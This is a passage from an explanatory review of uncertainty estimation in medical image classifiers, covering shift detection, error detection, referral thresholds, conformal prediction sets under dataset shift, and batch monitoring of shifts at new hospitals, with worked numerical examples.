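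Nine of the methods produce the spread of predictions that mutual information requires. On the transformer, mutual information detected the altered X-rays better than expected entropy for only three of the nine. Seven of the nine can be used on the ResNet, and mutual information was clearly better for four of them. Mutual information was better on both networks for deep ensembles and for a version that needs less compute, in which several output layers share one network. For the other methods, expected entropy often detected the shift at least as well as mutual information.

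The results also don't show that expected entropy measures ambiguity well. The X-ray collection marks some findings as uncertain instead of present or absent, and a measure of ambiguity should be higher for those. Even with the best of the three scores, nearly all methods detected the uncertain labels with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.62.

Baur and colleagues also found that the two parts were correlated for almost every method. They take this as evidence that the separation fails, because they think properly separated parts should be uncorrelated. That standard seems too strict, since a badly blurred X-ray can be both ambiguous and unlike the training images, and both parts should then be high.

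Expected entropy and mutual information are also linked through their formulas. Suppose two networks each compute the difference between the raw scores for "finding present" and "finding absent". If the differences are −1 and 1, expected entropy is 0.84 bits and mutual information is 0.16 bits. If they are 3 and 5, expected entropy is 0.17 bits and mutual information is 0.013 bits. The gap between the networks is 2 in both cases, but the softmax function (or its equivalent for a single finding) produces closer probabilities when both networks are confident in the same answer. An image on which the networks are less confident can therefore have more of both kinds of uncertainty, even if the gap between their raw scores is the same.

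One part can also be high when the other is low. For a single finding, the two parts add up to predictive entropy, which can't exceed 1 bit. When networks make confident but opposite predictions, mutual information is high and expected entropy has to be low, as with photograph C in the earlier example. This could explain why some of the correlations were negative, including those of deep ensembles and dropout on the ResNet in the shift test.

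The comparison on altered X-rays is better evidence than the correlations, but its shifts were synthetic. Noise and blur make an image unfamiliar, but they also hide detail, which makes the diagnosis more ambiguous. Baur and colleagues name motion artefacts as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. A rise in expected entropy on blurred X-rays is therefore what the theory predicts. Clear images of an unseen disease would be a harder test, because only mutual information should rise on them.

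Oh and colleagues come closer to such a test, since their unseen tissue types were real and the images undamaged. They did not report expected entropy, but they compared mutual information with predictive entropy in ensembles of four. Their models pre-trained on labelled tumour slides gave eight cases, with four architectures each tested on breast and colorectal images. Predictive entropy was better at finding unseen types in six of the eight, although by less than 0.01 in three of those six. It was better at finding errors on corrupted images in all eight. Subtracting expected entropy from predictive entropy, which gives mutual information, therefore usually did not improve shift detection and made error detection worse.

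Results on everyday photographs are no more encouraging. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found that none produced two scores that each measured only one source of uncertainty.

Some methods are better at one job than the other, even if their parts don't divide the jobs between them. On the chest X-rays, SWAG with a ResNet detected shift with an AUROC above 0.9, but it was clearly worse than most methods at finding errors and had an AUROC of only 0.52 for the uncertain labels. With the vision transformer, it was not among the best shift detectors. A developer could not predict this specialisation from the formulas and would have to test for it.

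Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would detect shift. With unlimited data from the familiar classes, the posterior would narrow to a single setting of the weights. Mutual information would then be zero for every image, including images of unfamiliar things, so it can't measure unfamiliarity. They illustrated this with a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a network that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the approximation became worse at detecting new classes, until it was little better than an ordinary network.

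The argument is strongest for a last layer on fixed features, where enough data can determine every weight. In a whole network, many settings of the weights may give the same answers on all familiar images but different answers on unfamiliar ones, and more familiar data would not remove that disagreement. However, the members of an actual ensemble may be too similar to show it.

### Is shift detection the wrong goal?

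Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge safety monitors only by how well they reject wrong predictions, not by how well they detect shift. They consider shift detection an unnecessary proxy because anyone with labelled test images can measure error detection directly.

They also object that nobody can say exactly where a distribution ends. When they brightened everyday photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Someone has to choose whether the images at 80% count as shifted, whereas a prediction is either right or wrong. They also compared six monitors on 54 combinations of network and shifted data, and found that the monitors that seemed best at detecting shift were not always the best at detecting errors.

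Li and colleagues object to the methods of shift detection, not to the goal. They measured how easily uncertainty about an image's label can be mistaken for a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct. Uncertainty scores distinguished these familiar photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

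Feature distance also has limits. Li and colleagues estimated how well any feature-based score could do by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar images and images from new classes, which a real detector would never have seen. On a difficult set of new classes, the AUROC stayed below 0.95, even with features from a very large network trained on images from across the internet. A more flexible classifier might have done better with the same features.

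Much of the remaining gap came from features irrelevant to the shift. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a particular set of new classes raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what the new images will be.

Oh and colleagues, among others, think that for mild shifts, such as images from another hospital, the classifier should often classify the images correctly instead of flagging them. The better it handles such shifts, the less its predictions can reveal them. Training a classifier to be uncertain about outside images can also make it less accurate. When Li and colleagues did this with a set of outside photographs, their network became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered versions of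 familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

The main reply is that unseen diseases need their own flag, because a classifier that has no label for a disease cannot identify it, however robust the classifier is. Guérin and colleagues recommend including images of new classes in tests of error detection. A monitor that missed unseen diseases would then score poorly on those tests, which would settle much of the dispute.

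Even a perfect error detector could miss a patient who needs care. For example, a photograph may show glaucoma in a patient without diabetic retinopathy. A retinopathy classifier that labels it "non-referable" is correct on the task it was built for, so the error detector would not flag it. The patient still needs an eye specialist, and only a flag for unusual images could prompt someone to look.

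A shift flag can also catch predictions that are right for a bad reason. Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the ruler or annotation out of each of their 478 shifted images and reran the classifier. Some diagnoses were right only with the object present. When they used softmax confidence to discard uncertain predictions, these diagnoses made up a larger share of the accepted shifted images. Such diagnoses count as successes in a test of error detection, but they could become errors at a clinic where rulers appear beside different kinds of lesions.

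Error detection is the right test for deciding which of the classifier's answers to trust. It should include unseen diseases wherever test images of them exist. The argument for a separate shift score depends on problems that this test leaves out, especially conditions that no label covers.

### Combining two scores

The two kinds of uncertainty don't have to be separated if a likely error and an unseen disease lead to the same action. Xia and Bouganis (2022) start from this observation in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They want to accept correct predictions on familiar classes and reject everything else, so confusing a misclassified image from a familiar class with an image from a new class does no harm.

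They also found a real case of the problem that Jaeger and colleagues describe, in which a score does better on a shift test by leaving errors on familiar images unflagged. In one test, the energy score, calculated from the raw class scores, detected new classes better than softmax did. But it was no better at separating new classes from correct predictions, and it gained its advantage by ranking errors on familiar images closer to correct predictions on familiar images.

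Their own score, SIRC, starts with softmax uncertainty and increases it when the features are unusual. With their default settings, it ranks images in the same order as

U = (1 − p) × (1 + exp(−(s + 3)))

Here p is the maximum softmax probability, and s is the number of standard deviations by which a feature-based score exceeds its average on familiar images. Unusual images have a negative s. One possible score is ViM's feature-based part, the residual, with its sign reversed.

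For an image with average features, s is 0 and the second factor is 1.05, so U is nearly the same as softmax uncertainty. If p is 0.95, U is about 0.05. If p is still 0.95 but the features are five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4 and U rises to 0.42, as high as for an image with average features and a p of 0.60. Most familiar images have s well above −3, so U ranks them almost as softmax uncertainty does and remains good at finding misclassifications among them.

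An extremely confident prediction can still go unflagged. If p is 0.9999, the features would have to be about 11 standard deviations below average to raise U to 0.42. SIRC therefore helps more with moderately confident mistakes than with the most confident ones.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC with a network trained on 200 classes of everyday photographs. They set each threshold to keep 95% of the correct predictions on familiar classes. Averaged over several datasets, softmax accepted 43% of the images from new classes, and SIRC with the residual accepted 35%. Across three architectures, SIRC's AUROC for detecting errors on familiar classes was at most 0.002 lower than that of the softmax-based score it builds on. ViM accepted 38% of the images from new classes, but its AUROC for detecting errors on familiar classes was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for softmax.

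Every shifted image in this test belonged to a new class, so rejecting it was always the right decision. On scans from a new machine, SIRC would also raise the uncertainty of many correct diagnoses.

A developer can give each of two scores its own threshold, rather than merging them into one number, and accept a prediction only if it passes both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this approach on everyday photographs with the F1 score. This score combines the share of accepted images that are familiar and correctly classified with the share of all familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

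With a network trained on CIFAR-100, softmax alone had an F1 of 67.4% when the new classes resembled the familiar ones (a near shift) and 57.0% when they were very different. Adding a threshold on a second score, ViM, raised these to 67.5% and 58.9%. None of the second scores tested raised the near-shift F1 by more than 0.3 points. The second score therefore helped least with near shifts, and a new disease on a familiar type of scan would probably be a near shift.

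These gains can't be negative, because the evaluation picks the best pair of thresholds on the test images. If the second score is useless, its threshold is set so low that every image passes. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore also ran a fairer check, in which they chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the example of new classes and then tested on handwritten digits. Softmax alone had an F1 of 24.4%, a feature-adjusted score called ReAct had 24.9%, and the two together had 26.0%. The best thresholds for the digits would have given the pair 31.9%, so most of the possible benefit was lost because the chosen thresholds did not suit the new kind of shift.

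Better training made a larger difference than adding a second score. The new training used stronger image alterations and a more stable way of setting the weights. With softmax alone, it raised F1 from 67.4% to 70.7% for similar new classes and from 57.0% to 61.4% for very different ones. Accuracy on familiar images also rose, from 77.3% to 81.7%, which would account for part of the F1 gains.

Anthony and Kamnitsas applied two thresholds to their skin and breast images, first discarding images with a high Mahalanobis distance, then predictions with low softmax confidence. Softmax confidence alone improved accuracy but barely changed the share of images with rulers or annotations. Mahalanobis distance alone removed many of those images, but the remaining predictions could be less accurate than those on the original set. Using both improved accuracy and left fewer shifted images.

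However, they also discarded more predictions. If two independent thresholds each flag 10% of the correct predictions on familiar images, a hospital that uses both will send 19% of those predictions to a human. A developer can lower that percentage by making both thresholds more lenient, but each will then miss more of the cases it is meant to catch.

Oh and colleagues point out that ViM and softmax scores from a single network can match or beat an ensemble if each is used for the task it suits. In the colorectal results above, ViM detected unseen tissue better than either score from the ensemble of four, and softmax detected errors slightly better. The ensemble still classified more of the corrupted images correctly, 87.8% compared with 84.4%.

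## How can uncertainty be used to refer cases and detect shift at a new hospital?

A hospital can refer the cases with the highest predictive uncertainty to a clinician, and it can monitor average uncertainty across many images for signs of dataset shift. Both uses require local data. A referral threshold copied from another site may send far too many or far too few cases for review, and a change in average uncertainty doesn't show whether the classifier has become less accurate.

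### Setting a referral threshold

The simplest way to set a referral threshold is by how many cases clinicians have time to review. If they can review 200 of every 1,000 photographs, the hospital can rank 1,000 recent photographs by uncertainty and set the threshold at the 200th most uncertain. This requires no diagnoses, so a new hospital can do it almost immediately. However, it limits only the workload, not the number of errors that remain among the photographs that aren't referred.

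In *RetinaGuard*, Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026) tested such budgets on a system that screens retinal photographs for 24 diseases. They call an automated decision unsafe if it is wrong about whether the retina is abnormal or misses a disease that is present. The weaker of their two networks made 280 unsafe decisions on 640 photographs. Referring the 128 least confident cases, a budget of 20%, caught 88 of them. Choosing referrals with a learned score that also used disagreement with a second network caught 119, but 161 of the 512 accepted decisions (31%) were still unsafe. With a stronger network, the learned score's advantage shrank to a few percentage points.

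A hospital can start from a target error rate instead, but it then needs images with confirmed diagnoses. Sulman and colleagues use a method called conformal risk control. For each possible threshold, they count the number k of calibration images, out of n, on which the system would accept an unsafe decision. They choose the most lenient threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate. With their 384 calibration photographs and a target of 5%, k can be at most 18. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next patient is an unsafe acceptance. With fewer than 19 labelled photographs, no threshold can meet a 5% target.

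The target limits unsafe automated decisions as a share of all patients, including those referred. With the weaker network, the system accepted 37.0% of cases at the nominal 5% level. If 5% of all patients received an unsafe automated decision, they would make up 13.5% of the accepted cases. A hospital that wants to limit errors among accepted cases must set its target for that rate, as Sulman and colleagues do with a second, stricter procedure.

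The guarantee also assumes that calibration images and new images are exchangeable, as they would be if all were drawn at random from the same pool. Images from another camera or another group of patients break this assumption.

### Why a threshold may not transfer

Suppose the entropy of a model's predictions at the old hospital follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A threshold of 0.51 then refers 20% of cases. If the mean is 0.35 at the new hospital, the same threshold refers 26%. If the mean is 0.25, it refers 15%. Either shift changes the readers' workload, whether or not the model makes more errors.

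A referral policy set at one hospital can refer more cases at another and still be wrong more often on the cases it accepts. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* fixed a policy on one collection of skin images and applied it to another. The policy accepted 32% of cases in the first collection and 11.5% in the second. Accuracy on accepted cases fell from 97.9% to 93.0%, so their error rate more than tripled.

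An uncertainty threshold set on one group of patients can accept too many or too few cases in another, depending on the network. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* studied this problem, which also arises in classification, in networks that outline tumours on scans. In the new group, most of the networks accepted 8 to 13 percentage points more cases than intended, while one accepted 40.7% instead of 70%.

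Thresholds for the diagnosis itself have the same weakness. When Chapagai and colleagues moved a chest X-ray network to Stanford Hospital, its sensitivity to oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, meaning it detected only one of 121 positive X-rays. The network still generally ranked X-rays with oedema above those without it, with a diagnostic AUROC over 0.82, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Sensitivity rose for some other findings.

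Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, found much the same in tuberculosis screening. For four models that compare an image with written descriptions, they set thresholds to give 95% sensitivity on one collection of chest X-rays. The thresholds kept that sensitivity in only 4 of 16 evaluations on other test sets. A conventional network trained on the same collection had a diagnostic AUROC of 0.999 on its validation images but 0.629 on each of two outside collections. Its ranking of images failed there too, which a new threshold can't fix.

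Resetting the referral threshold on local images restores the planned workload. It can also hide a problem, because a hospital that always refers the 20% of cases with the highest uncertainty will refer the same share however many errors the model makes. The hospital should therefore record how many cases the old threshold would have referred.

### Lung cancer slides from other hospitals

In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) ran the most favourable test of a transferred threshold. They chose their thresholds using only training data. They argue that earlier results were inflated because researchers chose thresholds after seeing the uncertainty of the validation images.

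Dolezal and colleagues trained networks on 941 slides to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. They cut each slide into small tiles and classified each tile 30 times with Monte Carlo dropout, using the standard deviation of the 30 predictions as the tile's uncertainty. They removed tiles whose uncertainty exceeded one threshold, then removed slides if the average uncertainty of the remaining tiles exceeded a second. To set the thresholds, they repeatedly held back parts of the training data and chose the values that maximised Youden's index for detecting errors. This index is the share of errors flagged plus the share of correct predictions left unflagged, minus 1.

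They then applied the thresholds unchanged to outside slides. The baseline in the table is a network without the uncertainty method.

| Test slides | Accuracy of baseline on all | Share kept as high-confidence | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancers, several institutions (416 patients) | 85.3% | 66–100% | 97.5% |
| Lung cancers, Mayo Clinic (186 patients) | 94.1% | 71–95% | 100% |
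| Squamous cell cancers of other organs (700 slides) | 98.6% | 66% | 99.8% |
| Adenocarcinomas of other organs (2,456 slides) | 76.3% | 59% | 95.2% |
| Other types of tumour (4,015 slides) | No correct label | 21% | No correct label |

For the lung cancers, the range for the share kept covers networks trained on different amounts of data, while the accuracies are for the largest training set. On the slides from several institutions, the baseline misclassified about 61 patients, and at most about 10 errors remained among the high-confidence predictions.

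The threshold referred about 17% of slides on average in tests on familiar data, and roughly twice that share of slides from other organs. Referral was worthwhile for adenocarcinomas, where 998 referrals reduced the baseline's errors from about 580 to about 70. It was mostly wasted effort for squamous cell cancers, where the threshold referred 238 slides although the baseline had made only about 10 errors.

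The last row is the most worrying. These tumours were neither adenocarcinomas nor squamous cell carcinomas, so the confident answers for 862 slides were all wrong. Referring 78% of the slides in this row is much better than referring none, but a laboratory could not rely on the threshold to catch tumours that its model has no label for.

Dolezal and colleagues conclude that their thresholds remain reliable under domain shift. This conclusion is reasonable for the lung slides, but they chose a task with two well-defined and roughly balanced classes. When one class was ten times as common as the other in training, high-confidence predictions were no better than ordinary ones, although the rarer class had at most 26 slides in those experiments. Screening programmes usually have such an imbalance. Youden's index also gives equal weight to the share of errors missed and the share of correct predictions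 referred, which few screening programmes would choose.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration can make a hospital's referral threshold work as intended if the threshold is stated as a probability, such as "refer if confidence is below 0.9". Suppose the raw scores for two classes differ by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98. If the network is overconfident and temperature scaling halves the difference, the confidence falls to 0.88 and the hospital refers the photograph.

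Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested whether a developer can recalibrate a classifier before seeing any labels from the new site. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks. Four were medical, with real changes in scanner, population or staining in mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and lymph node slides.

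For single networks, the best approach was to recalibrate on familiar validation images plus about a tenth as many photographs of everyday textures unrelated to any diagnosis. The textures plausibly help by making the network less confident in general, which would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. For ensembles, adding textures often did harm, and recalibrating each member on familiar images before averaging worked better. Ensembles and networks fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated after a shift, whichever recalibration method they used.

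Most of these methods don't change the predicted class, so they can't correct a wrong diagnosis. In a two-class task, temperature scaling also keeps cases in the same order of confidence, so a missed cancer that ranked among the most confident predictions stays there. Methods that choose a separate temperature for each image could change this order, but the calibration study by Roschewitz and colleagues did not measure whether errors became easier to find.

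### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses that contains the true one at a guaranteed rate. It works with any classifier. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) applied it to the five grades of retinopathy.

They used 366 labelled photographs for calibration. In the simplest version, each photograph's score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to its true grade, so a high score means a poor prediction. To miss the true grade at most a share α of the time, the developer sorts the n scores from low to high and takes the one at position

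⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a target of 90%, this is the 331st score. Suppose it is 0.85. The set for a new photograph then contains every grade with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives grades 0 to 4 probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.55, 0.17 and 0.03, the set is {1, 2, 3}.

The guarantee holds because, if the new photograph is exchangeable with the calibration photographs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 367 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 331 is therefore 331/367, or 90.2%. This is true even for a poor network, which produces larger sets. In *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026), the sets reached their targets in all tests on retinal, tissue and X-ray images, and more accurate models tended to have smaller sets.

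Researchers call the share of sets that contain the true diagnosis "coverage". Calling it "set coverage" avoids confusion with the share of cases a model decides on its own.

A natural referral rule is to accept a diagnosis when it is the only one in the prediction set and refer the case otherwise. Fewer than 90% of accepted diagnoses may be correct, even if 90% of all sets contain the true diagnosis. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get a set with one diagnosis, and the other 40 patients' larger sets all contain the true diagnosis. The ten misses are then all among the 60 accepted cases, an error rate of 17%.

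### The guarantee after a shift

Hasan and colleagues trained and calibrated their networks on APTOS, the Indian collection, then tested them on 455 photographs from IDRiD, a collection from another Indian clinic. Besides the simple score, they tried a cumulative score, which adds up the probabilities of the most likely grades, and a version of it that allows only neighbouring grades in a set.

| Network, target and score | Set coverage, APTOS | Set coverage, IDRiD | Set coverage, severe cases in IDRiD | Grades per set, IDRiD |
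|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, 90%, simple | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.4 |
| EfficientNet, 90%, cumulative | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.6 |
| EfficientNet, 90%, neighbouring grades | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50, 95%, cumulative | 97.8% | 90.7% | 75.0% | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50, 95%, neighbouring grades | 97.4% | 93.9% | 94.5% | 3.0 |

With the simple score, prediction sets meant to include the correct grade 90% of the time did so for 66% of IDRiD photographs overall and 30% of those showing severe retinopathy (grade 3). Severe cases made up about 5% of the training photographs but 18% of IDRiD. The sets grew from an average of 1.2 grades to 1.4 on the new photographs, which was far too little to maintain 90% coverage. In a separate test on Messidor-2 with a vision transformer, coverage with the cumulative score fell similarly, from 92.0% to 63.2%.

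Requiring the grades in each set to be neighbouring helped because a set that runs from moderate to proliferative disease must then also include severe disease. But the sets that gave the best result contained three of the five grades on average. A set such as {1, 2, 3} includes both referable and non-referable grades, so a clinician would still have to read the photograph.

Set coverage can also be high overall but low for the patients who matter most. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and the sets contain the true answer for 94% of healthy patients but only 14% of diseased ones. Overall coverage is 90%. If the disease becomes four times as common and nothing else changes, overall coverage drops to 78%. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes this mechanism in data from lung cancer patients. When few patients have the event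 of interest, such as a relapse or death, the patients without it determine the threshold.

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, found that set coverage on accepted skin lesion images from a new collection was 96.4% overall but only 77.0% for actinic keratosis. They used validation data to identify classes with poor set coverage, then gave each its own threshold, calculated from separate images. This raised set coverage for actinic keratosis to 97.0%. The gain on new collections was observed experimentally but is not guaranteed, because the new images are still not exchangeable with the old ones.

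For chest X-rays, changing the definition of a correct answer can be enough to break the guarantee. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) examined sets of computer-written reports that should include an acceptable one at least 70% of the time. The methods were calibrated with one automatic quality measure and judged by another, more clinical one. One method met the target only by keeping nearly all ten candidate reports. The other kept about five, and its sets included an acceptable one 67–68% of the time.

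The most direct repair is to recalibrate on labelled images from the new hospital. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) restored the coverage guarantee on lymph node slides with 1,000 such images. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* also used 1,000 images, from an outside collection of blood cells, and reached 90.2% coverage against a 90% target and 94.6% against a 95% target. At the 95% target, 6.4% of the outside images got a set with more than one cell type, which had not happened on familiar images.

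With a smaller calibration set, the guarantee still holds on average, but coverage at any one hospital varies more. For a target of 90%, the standard deviation of the true set coverage is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 calibration images and 3 points with 100. Rare diseases need more images, because a random sample of 1,000 with 5% severe cases has only 50 for calculating a separate threshold for severe disease.

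The developer must not use the same labels to improve the classifier. In *LATA*, Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) warn that a classifier tuned on its calibration images scores better on them than on new ones, which makes the threshold too strict and voids the guarantee. They smooth the predictions among similar images without using labels, and treat calibration and new images the same way. With 16 labelled images per class from the target data, this produced smaller sets at the same set coverage on chest X-rays, eye images and tissue slides.

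If only the prevalence has changed, the hospital may not need new labels. If it knows the new prevalence from patient records, it can reweight the old calibration images to match. It can also use a separate threshold for each diagnosis, which *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) describes as robust to such a shift. Neither remedy is enough when the images have also changed. In the skin lesion study with the transferred referral policy, the sets already had a separate threshold for each diagnosis, but their coverage still fell from 90.4% to 84.2%.

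### Testing a batch of images

A shift too small to detect in one image can be obvious in several hundred. Suppose again that mean entropy rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and the standard deviation stays at 0.25. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the AUROC for telling a new image from a familiar one is

Φ(0.05 / (0.25 × √2)) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.56

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar images would flag only about 7% of the new ones.

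The mean of a batch varies much less than a single score. For 400 independent images, its standard error is 0.25/√400 = 0.0125, so the new mean lies 4 standard errors above a well-measured reference mean. Chance alone would produce such a rise about once in 30,000 batches. With 100 images the distance is 2 standard errors, and with 25 it is only 1. (Entropy can't be negative, so the individual scores can't follow this bell curve exactly, but the mean of 400 scores comes close to one.)

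The calculation assumes that the images are independent. If the 400 photographs show both eyes of 200 patients, and each patient's two photographs always have the same entropy, the distance drops to 2.8 standard errors. The reference mean also has sampling error. If it comes from only 400 images, the difference between the two means is again about 2.8 standard errors.

Larger batches detect smaller shifts but delay the alarm. A clinic that takes 40 photographs a day needs ten working days to collect 400. If it tests each new batch and raises an alarm at 1.64 standard errors, about one batch in 20 will cause a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 3 standard errors reduces the rate to about one in 740.

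Mean entropy can rise without anything being wrong, because a larger share of the photographs is referable. Suppose entropy averages 0.25 for non-referable photographs and 0.50 for referable ones. The overall mean is then 0.30 if 19% of photographs are referable, as in EyePACS, and 0.35 if 41% are, as in APTOS. A change in prevalence alone can therefore produce the whole rise in the example, even if the model handles each kind of photograph as before.

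Mean entropy can also stay the same while patients come to harm. Suppose a new camera doesn't show small haemorrhages, and the probability of "referable" falls from 0.90 to 0.10 for 20 diseased patients. Both probabilities have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mean doesn't change, but the model now misses all 20 patients.

For this reason, testing the class probabilities is better than testing their entropy. The usual method, called black box shift detection, compares the distribution of each class's probability in the new batch with its distribution in a reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With five grades there are five tests, so each uses a p value threshold of 0.01 to keep the overall false alarm rate at about 5%. In the camera example, the test could detect that fewer patients have a high probability of "referable".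 But if the disease became more common at the same time, the two changes could cancel out.

### Telling prevalence shift from acquisition shift

To identify shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) combined the test on model outputs with a test on image features from a self-supervised network, which learns from images without labels. Its training doesn't lead it to discard details just because they don't help with one diagnosis, as a classifier's training may.

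The feature test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much more images resemble others from their own set than images from the other set. To get a p value, the software shuffles the images between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones.

The two tests detected different shifts. On mammograms from a changed mix of scanners, the output test detected 25% of shifts with 250 examinations, while feature tests with trained networks detected at least 80%. The output test also detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. It did better than the feature tests on prevalence shifts, of which the feature tests detected fewer than half on average. Together, the two tests detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift with 1,000 images, and false alarms stayed near 5% on most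 datasets.

Features from a network trained on everyday photographs worked well, sometimes better than features from networks trained on the same kind of medical image. A hospital could therefore use a publicly available network. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens had earlier found feature tests less accurate than output tests for retinopathy models. The two studies used different features, which may explain part of the disagreement.

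Once the combined test finds a shift, the software tries to identify it:

1. It estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
2. It resamples the reference set to match that prevalence. For example, it might raise the share of referable photographs from 19% to 41%.
3. It repeats the feature test. If the difference has disappeared, the cause is prevalence shift alone.
4. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed. The software then repeats the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

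With 500 images, this procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of acquisition shifts (using 250 examinations for mammograms). With 1,000 images, it identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. It identified 100% of mixed shifts in retinal photographs, but only 77% in one chest X-ray collection when scanner and prevalence changed together. The retinal result probably overstates the procedure's accuracy, because the shift came from mixing three whole collections from different countries, with images ranging from high quality to phone pictures.

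Mixed shifts are hard partly because the first step depends on the model's outputs. If a new scanner makes healthy images look diseased, the estimated prevalence will be too high. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients. To tell them apart, the hospital needs the records that come with the images, such as age, sex and scanner type.

Identifying the type of shift helps the hospital choose a remedy. Recalibrating the outputs may be enough for a prevalence shift but not for an acquisition shift, which may require making the new images look more like the old ones or fine-tuning the model. Either test can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, since a different proportion of women doesn't necessarily make the diagnoses less accurate.

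### Monitoring in practice

Roschewitz and colleagues propose running their method continuously on a rolling window of recent images, with up to 2,000 reference images and about 500 new ones. They tested it by drawing samples from existing collections 200 times for each shift. Koch and colleagues also ran a retrospective simulation. Neither study followed a working clinic, so neither measured how often staff would act on an alarm or whether patients would benefit. The referral studies by Dolezal and colleagues and Sulman and colleagues also used stored images. Sulman and colleagues cite a systematic review of foundation models for eye disease that found strong results on outside data but no routine clinical use.

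Because tests that don't use labels can miss harmful changes, a hospital also needs experts to check a random sample of the diagnoses the model made alone. If 300 such diagnoses contain no errors, the error rate among all of them is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce an error-free sample only 5% of the time. To look for missed disease, the hospital should draw the sample from patients whom the model confidently classified as healthy.
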